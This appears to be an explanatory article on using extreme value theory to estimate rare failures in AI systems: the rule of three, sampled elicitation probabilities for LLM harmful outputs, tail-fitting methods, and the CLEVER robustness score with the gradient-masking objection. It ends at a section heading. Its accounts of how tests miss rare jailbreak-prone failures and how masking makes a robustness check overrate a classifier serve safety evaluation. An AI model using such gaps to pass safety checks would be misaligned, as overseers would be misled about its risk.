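# Extreme value theory in machine learning safety: estimating the probability of catastrophic model failures

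## Why can thousands of safe test results not rule out a rare failure?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events rarer than any on record. It is best known for its use in flood protection, where engineers use sixty years of river levels to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. Researchers in machine learning safety apply the same mathematics to systems such as image classifiers, driving software and chatbots. They test a system on a limited number of inputs and infer how badly it may fail over the far larger number it will receive in use.

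That gap is very wide for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. In July 2025 users sent ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. At that rate, ten thousand messages, which would be a large safety test, arrived in about a third of a second. ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's engineering post *Rapidly scaling online storage to serve over 1 billion ChatGPT users* (September 2026).

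Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a hypothetical chat model that usually refuses improper requests but will probably give in to one prompt in every hundred million. A test of a million prompts has only about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred of them.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean test establish, then? Suppose that every use of a system fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that m tests all pass is (1 − p)^m, which shrinks as p grows. At some value of p a clean sheet becomes a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

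(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives m × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/m. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the test would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/m the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and they call this approximation the rule of three.

The rule comes from medicine, where Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons who claimed zero mortality for their series of operations to use it, and recommended it for samples larger than 30.

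By this rule, if an AI system passes ten thousand tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3/10,000, or 0.0003. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure per billion uses, a developer would need three billion tests without a failure. The same rule applies to self-driving cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That distance is three divided by the death rate.

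Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts instead from a known failure rate and calculates how often a system with that rate would pass a test with no failures. The table gives Kaur's figures for several test sizes, along with the expected number of failures in a billion uses. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

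| True failure rate | Clean sheet in 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 10,000 |

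Kaur still sees some value in such tests. For a failure that happens once in a hundred uses, 299 clean prompts are enough to meet the 95% standard, and most public test suites are larger than that. But if the failure is much rarer, a safe system and a dangerous one will both almost certainly pass.

The bound is also easy to misread as an estimate. A system that has passed 10,000 tests may have a failure rate of 0.0003, a thousandth of that, or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. If two equally safe systems have passed 1,000 and 100,000 tests without a failure, anyone who treats the bounds as estimates will judge the less-tested system a hundred times more dangerous.

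The 3/m bound depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tests are independent, but test authors often write prompts in families, as variations on a template. A model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others, so the later ones add little information. By Kaur's approximate correction, if prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, the effective size of a test is about 29% of its nominal size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent prompts, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to about 2%.

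The test inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the system receives in use. A difference between the two, called a distribution shift, can void the bound altogether. Kaur gives the example of a system whose failures all lie in a region of inputs that users visit constantly but testers almost never do. Testing finds no failures, yet the deployed system fails nearly every time. Some mismatch certainly exists in practice. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries were ordinary conversations, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match the requests of real attackers.

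Removing the shift would not remove the problem of scale. If each of n uses fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0003, the chance of at least one failure is 26% over a thousand uses, 95% over ten thousand and practically certain over a hundred thousand. The expected number of failures is a different quantity, n × p. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The paper treats the two quantities as equal, which is nearly right only when n × p is well below one. Here the expected number is one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

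### Scores in place of passes and fails

More safe test results lower the upper bound on the failure probability, but only in inverse proportion to the number of tests. To lower it faster, a tester has to get more information from each test.

A record of 10,000 passed tests doesn't show which inputs nearly caused a failure. It also reveals little about how rare failures are. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when failures are much rarer than one in m, the failure rate observed in m tests is almost always exactly zero, whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Flood engineers avoid this problem by recording the river's height rather than only whether it topped the dyke each year. The heights show how close the river came to the top in the worst years, and how quickly levels climb from an ordinary bad year to an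 exceptional one.

For language models, something like a height is a query's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Responses vary because models choose their words partly at random. Given a query, a model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, draws one, and repeats, so the same query can bring a refusal many times and compliance once. Of two queries that a model refused in testing, one may have an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, yet a pass/fail record enters both as passes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) makes the same point about whole models. In a single-sample test, a model that refuses at first but occasionally complies looks the same as one that refuses reliably.

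Angell and colleagues measured how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, with no special wording to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most probable next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

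Sampling a prompt a few times is not enough to rule out failure. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of its prompt-model pairs showed no failure in three samples. Three samples are too few for the shortcut 3/m, but the exact equation still applies. If the samples are independent, three without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 63%.

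All these figures depend on a judge, the procedure that labels a response harmful or harmless. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) says the judge is usually a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Most large studies use a classifier. The classifier in Angell and colleagues' experiment scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different threshold would have given different probabilities for the same model.

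Errors by the classifier that judges responses matter more as failures become rarer. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of queries would have at least one false alarm among 10,000 samples, which is not far below the 74% found for Llama-3.1-8B. False alarms at that rate are unlikely to explain the result, because the same classifier found harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B for far fewer queries. Still, anyone estimating a probability of one in a million needs to know whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless responses about that often.

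Elicitation probability is one example of a risk score, a continuous number that is higher the closer a system comes to failing on an input. Other systems need different scores. Schwarzer and Niekum, for example, used expected regret for a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without stepping into traps. Expected regret is how far the agent's average result falls short of the best possible one.

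A tester can use the scores to describe the whole upper end, or tail, of their distribution. The evaluation set is the m inputs that the tester scores before release, and the deployment set is the n inputs that the system receives in use. The survival function S(x) is the fraction of inputs whose score exceeds x. The tail quantile Q(n) is the score that one input in n exceeds, so S(Q(n)) = 1/n. For example, if one query in a thousand has an elicitation probability above 0.02, then S(0.02) = 0.001 and Q(1,000) = 0.02.

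An evaluation set gives rough estimates of points on this curve. The scores sorted from highest to lowest are the order statistics, and the k highest are the top-k order statistics. Among 1,000 scores, the tenth highest is roughly Q(100) and the highest is roughly Q(1,000). A deployment of a million inputs requires Q(1,000,000), for which the tester has no direct estimate. The limit theorems of extreme value theory restrict the shapes a tail can take, so the tester can use a few high scores to estimate the curve beyond them.

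### How often, how bad and how harmful

"The risk of failure" can mean several things, and two hypothetical models show why the distinction matters. The leaky model has an elicitation probability of one in a million on every query. The brittle model always fails on one query in a million and never fails on the rest. Over a million random queries, each model will produce one failure on average and has about a 63% chance of producing at least one.

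Someone who wants a harmful answer from the leaky model should expect to need about a million queries, whichever ones they choose. But anyone who finds the right query for the brittle model can get the answer on demand and share the query with others.

Jones and colleagues have separate measures for these aspects of risk. Their aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single response. It extends the earlier formula to queries with different elicitation probabilities:

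1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The two models are equal on this measure. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. It is always one in a million for the leaky model, and it is 1 for the brittle model whenever the n queries include its bad query. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at one half, it is zero for the leaky model and one in a million for the brittle one.

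None of these measures includes the damage a failure does. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, but a risk score for a language model usually covers only the probability. A query that draws a swear word half the time has a much higher elicitation probability than one that draws working instructions for a weapon once in a million responses, though the second could do far more harm. A forecast of the highest score therefore estimates how readily the system will fail on its worst input, and someone still has to judge separately how much harm that failure would do.

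Researchers have three main ways to learn about failures that ordinary testing misses. They can extrapolate from the highest scores in the evaluation set, as extreme value theory does. They can use importance sampling, which deliberately samples from conditions where failures are common and then corrects the estimate for that bias. Or they can search directly for inputs that cause a failure, which may prove that the failure exists but does not by itself show how often users will encounter it. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because deliberately provoking many severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation. For Wu and Hilton, another advantage is that extrapolation might still work when a bad input exists but nobody can find it.

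## How does extreme value theory estimate events rarer than any observed?

To extrapolate from an evaluation set, a tester must extend a curve beyond the highest observed score. Many curves fit the observed scores about equally well but can diverge just beyond the highest one. Extreme value theory narrows the choice with two theorems, one about the largest value in a sample and one about the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold. Both lead to the same small family of curves and apply to nearly every continuous distribution in common use.

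### The largest value in a sample

Take n independent draws from a distribution and let Mₙ be the largest. As n grows, Mₙ simply climbs towards the highest value the distribution allows, or without limit if there is no highest value. To find a pattern in it, statisticians shift and rescale it as n grows. The exponential distribution, whose survival function is S(x) = e^(−x), is the easiest case. One draw stays below x + ln n with probability 1 − e^(−x)/n, and the maximum stays below that level only if all n draws do:

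P(Mₙ − ln n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x))

The maximum of a million draws tends to be about 6.9 higher than the maximum of a thousand, but the two maxima vary around their typical values in almost the same way.

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem extends this result to other distributions. Suppose that, for some constants aₙ > 0 and bₙ, the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ approaches a limiting distribution, and that this limit is not just a single value. Then the limit must have the form

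H(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ))

wherever the square bracket is positive. The parameter μ sets the location and ψ the scale, while ξ is the tail shape. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/ψ)), as in the exponential example. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook, credit Fisher and Tippett with the first statement of the theorem, in 1928, and Gnedenko with the first rigorous proof, in 1943.

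Only a few limiting distributions are possible because the maximum of several group maxima is also the maximum of the whole sample. If a very large sample is split into k equal groups, its highest value is the highest of the k group maxima, so the distribution of that value is approximately H(x)^k. But that value is also the maximum of one large sample, so its distribution must be H again, apart from a shift and a change of scale. Only distributions of the form above have this property.

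Similarly, the central limit theorem shows that averages of large samples are approximately normal. It guarantees a limit for any distribution with a finite variance, whereas the theorem for maxima only restricts what the limit can be if one exists.

### Values above a threshold

Keeping only the maximum from each batch of tests wastes data, because the second-highest score in one batch may be higher than the maximum of another. The second theorem uses every score above a threshold u.

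It follows from the first by a short argument. The maximum of n draws stays below x with probability (1 − S(x))^n, which is close to exp(−n × S(x)) when S(x) is small. If this is also close to H(x), then S(x) must be close to [1 + ξ(x − μ)/ψ]^(−1/ξ) divided by n. Dividing S(u + y) by S(u) gives the probability that a score already above u exceeds it by more than y:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

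where σ = ψ + ξ(u − μ). At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). This is the survival function of the generalized Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters, the shape ξ and the scale σ.

By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the probability that (X − u)/σ exceeds z, given that X exceeds u, approaches (1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ) as u rises towards the top of the distribution, for a suitable scale σ that depends on u. Pickands (1975) used this result in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* to estimate the probabilities of very large future observations. According to Smith and Weissman, he proved that it holds for exactly those distributions whose maxima have a limit, and that ξ is the same in both limits.

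The generalized Pareto distribution also keeps its form as the threshold rises. If the exceedances over a threshold u follow it with shape ξ and scale σ, the exceedances over a higher threshold v follow it with shape ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). *Extremes and regular variation* (2020) notes that no other distribution has this property. Because of it, ξ no longer changes once the approximation is good, so a tester can hope to learn about very high scores from moderately high ones.

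### Bounded, exponential and heavy tails

The sign of ξ determines how the tail behaves beyond the data. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite point, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. For example, if a bus leaves every ten minutes and someone arrives at a random time, their wait is equally likely to be any length up to ten minutes, which gives ξ = −1.

An exponential tail has ξ = 0. The time until the next call at a switchboard has such a tail if callers ring independently and at a steady rate. However long the operator has already waited, the remaining wait has the same distribution. The normal distribution, which describes adult heights fairly well, also has ξ = 0 in the limit, although its tail falls faster than an exponential one.

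When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and the survival function falls like a power of x. Insurance claims often have heavy tails. Smith and Weissman describe 393 claims by a multinational oil company over 15 years, in which the largest claim made up 26% of the total cost and the ten largest 55%.

The table shows what fraction of the scores above a threshold would lie much further up, for one tail of each type.

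| Tail shape ξ | More than 2σ above u | More than 5σ above u | More than 10σ above u |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (bounded) | 7.8% | none | none |
| 0 (exponential) | 13.5% | 0.67% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 (heavy) | 25% | 8.2% | 2.8% |

At 2σ, the three tail probabilities differ by a factor of about three. With the heavy tail, one exceedance in 36 goes beyond 10σ, compared with one in 22,000 with the exponential tail and none with the bounded tail.

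### Peaks over threshold, with an example

Peaks over threshold turns the second theorem into a procedure. The tester chooses a threshold u that is high but still leaves a useful number of scores above it, and subtracts u from each of those scores. The next step is to fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the differences, usually by maximum likelihood, which means finding the ξ and σ that would make the observed values most probable. (If ξ is known to be zero, the best σ is simply the average difference.) The estimated probability of a score above x is then

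P(X > x) ≈ (share of scores above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The tester can count the share above u directly, so only the other factor involves extrapolation.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 scores exceed u, that the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0, and that the system fails when its score passes u + 10. With an exponential tail, the highest of the 500 would typically lie about ln 500, or 6.2, above the threshold, so no test is likely to have come close to failing. The estimated failure probability is

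0.05 × e^(−10) ≈ 0.0000023

or about 2 in a million. If the tester had recorded only passes and fails, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

The reliability of the lower figure depends partly on how precisely ξ is estimated. *Estimating Tails of Probability Distributions* (Smith, 1987) shows that, in large samples, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k when ξ is above −1/2, where k is the number of exceedances. With an estimated ξ of 0 and 500 exceedances, the standard error is about 1/√500, or 0.045, which gives a 95% interval for ξ of 0 ± 0.088.

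The next table shows how much an error of 0.088 changes the forecast when σ stays at 1. The last column gives Q(1,000,000), the one-in-a-million score.

| ξ | Estimated failure probability | Expected failures in a billion uses | Q(1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.088 | about 2 in a trillion | 0.002 | u + 7.0 |
| 0 | about 2 in a million | 2,300 | u + 10.8 |
| 0.088 | about 4 in 100,000 | 38,000 | u + 18.1 |

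The highest and lowest probabilities differ by a factor of about 20 million, whereas the share of scores above u is uncertain by only about 9% either way. Even the pessimistic estimate is about eight times lower than the rule-of-three bound, so the scores have added some information, but the tester still can't say whether a billion uses would bring tens of thousands of failures or none.

Holding σ fixed exaggerates the range somewhat, because ξ and σ are estimated from the same scores, and a sample that gives a higher ξ tends to give a lower σ. Near ξ = 0, σ falls on average by as much as ξ rises, and vice versa. If each shifts by 0.088 in opposite directions, the estimates run from about 3 in 10 billion to about 2 in 100,000, which is still a factor of nearly 70,000.

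The range is also lopsided, so using only the single best value of ξ understates the probability of failure. Averaging that probability over the plausible values of ξ, with σ again fixed at 1, gives about 7 in a million, three times the original estimate. If ξ were below −0.1, the fitted tail would end before u + 10 and the estimate would be exactly zero.

An estimate of zero probability can be badly wrong. In June 2021 the temperature in Kelowna, British Columbia, reached 44.6°C, more than five degrees above the second-highest annual maximum in a record that began in 1984. Smith and Weissman fitted an extreme value model to the data up to 2020, allowing for how warm the region was each year. The model gave a 44% probability that 44.6°C was above the highest temperature possible in 2021. They got a more useful estimate than zero by averaging over the uncertainty in the model's parameters,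 which gave about a 1 in 300 chance of reaching 44.6°C that year.

### Estimates from the k highest scores

A tester can use the k highest scores (the top-k order statistics), with k fixed in advance, instead of fixing a threshold and using every score above it. The next highest score then serves as the threshold.

For heavy tails, the best-known method of this kind comes from 1975, when Hill, in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, showed how to estimate ξ from the form of the tail alone, with no assumption about the rest of the distribution. If the tail is an exact power law above u, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution whose mean is ξ. The Hill estimator is therefore an average of logarithms. With the scores in descending order, x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

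ξ ≈ [ln(x₁/xₖ₊₁) + ln(x₂/xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(xₖ/xₖ₊₁)] / k

The oil company's ten largest claims, in the units of the original study, were 776.2, 268.0, 142.0, 131.0, 95.8, 56.8, 46.2, 45.2, 40.4 and 30.7. If the tenth claim is the threshold, dividing each of the other nine by it and averaging the logarithms of the results gives an estimate for ξ of 1.24. A tail with ξ above 1 is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

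Weissman's method extrapolates by multiplying the threshold by r^ξ, where r is how many times rarer the target event is than exceeding the threshold. Nine of 393 claims exceeded 30.7. A size exceeded once in 3,930 claims is 90 times rarer, so its estimated value is 30.7 × 90^1.24, or about 8,300, more than ten times the largest claim on record. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly ξ/√k, which is 0.41 here. Moving ξ up or down by one standard error changes the estimate to 54,000 or 1,300.

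The Hill estimator has a smaller standard error than maximum likelihood, but it works only when ξ is positive. It also depends on where the scale has its zero, so adding 100 to every score would change the estimate without changing the risks. This is a problem for the many risk scores that, unlike money, have no natural zero.

If the tail is instead exponential, with S(x) falling like e^(−x/σ), then ln S(x) plotted against x is a straight line with slope −1/σ. S is about i/m at the i-th highest of m scores, so the tester can plot ln(i/m) against that score for the top k, fit a line and extend it. Suppose the line fitted to the top ten of 1,000 scores puts Q(100) at 5 and Q(1,000) at 7. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 2 to the score, so the estimate of Q(1,000,000) is 13. Jones and colleagues' Gumbel-tail method, designed for language models, fits such a line to the ten highest transformed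 scores.

The points on such a plot make the fit look more reliable than it is, because their errors are not independent. A chance gap between two scores shifts every higher point too. Aban and Meerschaert (2004), in *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*, studied the equivalent line for power laws, where both axes are logarithmic. Allowing for this dependence gave better estimates, closely related to Hill's. For an exponential tail, the counterpart of Hill's formula is the average amount by which the top k scores exceed the (k+1)th highest score. It estimates σ with a standard error of σ/√k, or 32% of σ when k is ten. In the example, that would give the forecast of 13 a standard error of about 2.5.

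### How far down the tail to go

All of these methods require choosing u or k. A high threshold leaves few scores, so the estimates vary a lot from sample to sample. A low threshold includes ordinary scores, to which the limit theorems do not yet apply, and so biases the estimate of ξ.

Raising the threshold to reduce bias would make the estimate in the worked example less precise. Suppose only 100 scores exceeded the new threshold. If the tail really is exponential, the threshold would be about 1.6 higher and the central estimate would stay at 2 in a million. But the standard error of ξ would rise to 0.1, and the estimates at the ends of the 95% interval for ξ would be zero and 7 in 100,000.

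The bias can persist far into the tail, as it does for the normal distribution, whose shape ξ approaches its limit of 0 extremely slowly. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives a formula for the effective shape at any level. It is about −0.20 at the score that one normal draw in 20 exceeds, and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million score. A tester who fits the top 5% of normal scores will therefore usually find a bounded tail, although the normal distribution has no upper bound. Smith and Weissman nevertheless advise against forcing ξ to zero, because the model with a free ξ fits the available data much better, even though the maximum it implies may not exist.

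Nobody has found a rule that settles the choice of threshold. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures and try them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova, Italy. On one standard plot, the curve seems to stabilize at a threshold of around 50 mm. An automated version of the same check picked 13.6 mm, the lowest candidate, which 663 of the totals exceeded. Always using a fixed fraction of the data, such as the top 5%, doesn't solve the problem either, because the fraction has to shrink as the sample grows for the estimate to converge on the true value. Even so, Belzile and Davison would want at least 20 or so exceedances for any fit.

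Users of the Hill estimator usually plot the estimate for every k and look for a flat stretch. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult because the curve can be very rough. In *How to Make a Hill Plot*, Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000) found that a different way of plotting the values is more revealing unless the data follow an exact power law.

Different estimates of ξ don't always lead to different forecasts. In the Padova data, the maximum-likelihood estimates of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated hundred-year rainfall barely changed, presumably because changes in σ compensated. The equivalent forecast from the Hill estimator rose steadily as more data were included. It therefore makes sense to repeat a forecast at several thresholds to check whether the forecast itself is stable.

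### What has to be true of the system

The standard errors above measure only sampling error, not the possibility that the model of the tail is wrong. Coles (2001), in *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values*, concedes that extrapolating to unseen levels takes "a leap of faith", but argues that some decisions require extrapolation and that no other method has a better justification. That argument is reasonable for a sea wall, which an engineer has to build to some height. It is weaker for an AI system whose developer could postpone the release. In both cases, the accuracy of the forecast depends on four assumptions.

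The scores must be independent draws. Prompts written from one template break this condition, as they do for the rule of three. Successive actions by an agent working on one task also break it, since one early mistake may produce a run of high scores. Five hundred exceedances from 50 such runs contain much less information than 500 independent ones, so the true standard error of ξ will be larger than 0.045. Hydrologists traditionally dealt with storms that last several days by keeping only the peak of each. A tester can do the same by keeping only the worst score from each template or task. A fault shared by several agents is a further problem because it may cause harm in many places at once.

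The scores must also come from one fixed distribution, the same one the system will meet in use. Coles uses the example of Port Pirie in South Australia, where the annual maximum sea levels from 1923 to 1987 show no strong sign of change. Even so, he warns that a "1000-year" level means something only if conditions stay stable, and that it is more realistic to speak of levels that are improbable under current conditions. Conditions change much faster for a language model. The distribution of its scores depends on who uses it and for what, on its standing instructions and sampling settings, and on the classifier that judges its answers. Retraining the model also changes the distribution, so scores collected beforehand can't be assumed to describe the retrained model.

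The tail must have a limit of the kind the theorems describe, which means the distribution must belong to a "domain of attraction". Pickands noted that all common continuous distributions satisfy his condition. One exception is the distribution with S(x) = 1/ln x, whose tail is so heavy that one draw in a hundred exceeds e^100, a number with 44 digits. Discreteness is a more practical concern. Smith and Weissman note that distributions on whole numbers, such as the Poisson, are often too lumpy to have a smooth limit. Many risk scores are also discrete. A classifier that grades answers in steps of 0.25 can give only five scores, and an elicitation probability estimated from ten responses can only be a multiple of one tenth.

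An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, so its true tail can't be heavy, but a fit to moderately high values may still give a positive ξ. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found this in toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for the output of four language models. Fitting the top 5% of raw scores gave ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no ceiling, and fitted the top 1%, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. The forecast therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as the choice of threshold.

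Finally, the threshold must lie in the part of the tail where the limiting form holds, and the same form must continue as far as the failures of interest. Coles describes this as an assumption that the underlying process is smooth enough to allow extrapolation. The assumption has some physical basis for river levels, since exceptional floods mostly come from more of the same rain that causes ordinary high water. But a learned system may fail in ways unrelated to its ordinary bad answers, such as when it responds to one odd string of characters from its training data.

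Suppose the system in the worked example has such a fault, which one input in 100,000 triggers and which always causes a failure. The true failure probability is then about 12 in a million rather than 2, but a test of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of never triggering the fault. In that case, the scores would look exactly like those of a system without the fault. The tester would make the same forecast for both systems, and no diagnostic test of the fitted tail could distinguish them.

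## How was the theory first applied to neural networks and automated vehicles?

A 2018 dispute over CLEVER, a test for image classifiers, concerned a hidden fault of this kind. CLEVER uses extreme value theory to estimate how much an image must change before a classifier mislabels it. An attacker can often cause a wrong label by altering the pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

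A successful attack shows that changing an image by a certain amount is enough to fool the network, but a better attack might need a smaller change. To guarantee robustness, a developer needs a lower bound, a distance from the original image within which no attack can succeed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, which estimates that distance without running any attacks.

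### From slopes to a safe distance

A classifier computes a score for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest score. For an image x₀, let g(x₀) be the chosen label's score minus another label's score. The classifier can switch to that other label only if this difference falls to zero. If the difference never falls by more than L per unit of distance from x₀, it stays positive for every change to the image smaller than g(x₀)/L. For example, if g(x₀) is 2 and L is 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the classifier switch to the other label.

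L is the largest slope, or gradient norm, anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image. Software can easily compute the slope at any one point, but nobody can search the whole ball, because an image in the ImageNet collection consists of 150,528 numbers. Weng and colleagues therefore estimated L from a sample:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, compute the slope at each and keep the largest.
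2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 batch maxima from 512,000 slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood. This is the limiting distribution for maxima when ξ is negative, and it can be written as exp(−[(a − y)/b]^c) for y below the endpoint a, with c = −1/ξ.
4. Use a as the estimate of L.

The score for that pair of labels is then

CLEVER = min(g(x₀)/a, R)

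For an attack that may aim at any wrong label, the tester repeats the procedure for each one and takes the lowest score.

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the size of the changes that a strong attack, developed by Carlini and Wagner, needed to succeed. The table gives their results for three ImageNet classifiers when the attacker aims for a random wrong label. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image's pixel values.

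| Classifier | Average change in successful attacks | Average CLEVER score | Images whose score exceeded the attack's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

A true lower bound would never exceed the size of a successful attack. For Inception-v3, the score exceeded it on almost a quarter of the images, although Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. The error was larger for a network with one hidden layer, trained on the small CIFAR-10 images. When the attacker aimed at the runner-up label, the average score was 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average change of only 0.262.

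The scores were more reliable when Weng and colleagues measured distance by the largest change to any single number in the image. Then no score for the three ImageNet classifiers exceeded the distance of a successful attack. But the average scores were a fifth or less of the distance the better attack needed, so they may have been far too low.

The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the batch maxima well. On every network, a standard goodness-of-fit test rejected it for fewer than 7% of images. But a good fit to the maxima is weak evidence about the endpoint, which lies beyond the data.

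The sampling is also a problem, because almost all of a ball's volume in 150,528 dimensions lies next to its surface. In a ball of radius 5, the share of the volume within 4.99 units of the centre is (4.99/5)^150,528, or about 10^−131. A uniform sample therefore consists almost entirely of points about 5 units from the image, whereas the attacks in the table succeeded at about 0.6 units. If the slope is unusually steep close to the image, the sample is unlikely to show it.

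### The staircase objection

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes a case in which the sample misses the steep places almost entirely. An ordinary classifier that is easy to fool is given an extra first step, which rounds every number in the image to one of 256 levels. Digital images usually have 256 levels anyway, so the classifier works much as before and is still easy to fool. But its output is now flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps between the levels. All 512,000 sampled slopes would be zero, and CLEVER would rate the classifier as extremely robust.

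CLEVER assumes that the slope has a finite maximum. A function with jumps has none, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramp takes up a fraction δ of each step, it is 1/δ times as steep as the original function, and a random value lands on it with probability δ. Narrowing the ramps therefore increases the true maximum slope and reduces the chance of sampling it.

The same thing can happen by accident, because some units in a network respond so weakly to very large inputs that a computer rounds their gradient to zero. Researchers use the term "gradient masking" for this loss of useful gradients, whether intended or not. They already knew that it defeats attacks that follow the gradient, and Goodfellow argued that CLEVER has the same weakness and gives the user no warning. Goodfellow also objected, more generally, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

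*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that the score was designed for people who know how their network processes its inputs. Someone who knows about a rounding step can keep it when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing gradients, since rounding barely changes the image. The paper tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with two masking defences, coarser colours and JPEG compression. For random wrong labels, the average score was 0.356 without a defence, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with compression. Neither defence raised the score, so the correction worked as intended.

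The reply also introduced a second-order score, which takes account of how quickly the slope itself changes. If s is the slope at the original image and K is the greatest curvature in the ball, the estimated safe distance is

[√(s² + 2K × g(x₀)) − s] / K

or R if that is smaller. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up label, but for only 24% when it was a random label. The tester still has to estimate K from a sample, so a small region of high curvature can go unnoticed just as a small steep region can.

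The reply covers masking that the designer knows about, but it doesn't help a designer who is unaware of a steep region, so Goodfellow's general objection stands. CLEVER may still be useful for comparing similar networks. A score far below the distortion of the best attack found so far may also hint that a stronger attack exists. But CLEVER can't certify that a classifier is safe. It also doesn't estimate how often a deployed classifier will fail, because it concerns only whether a bad input exists near a given image.

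### Estimating the worst prediction errors

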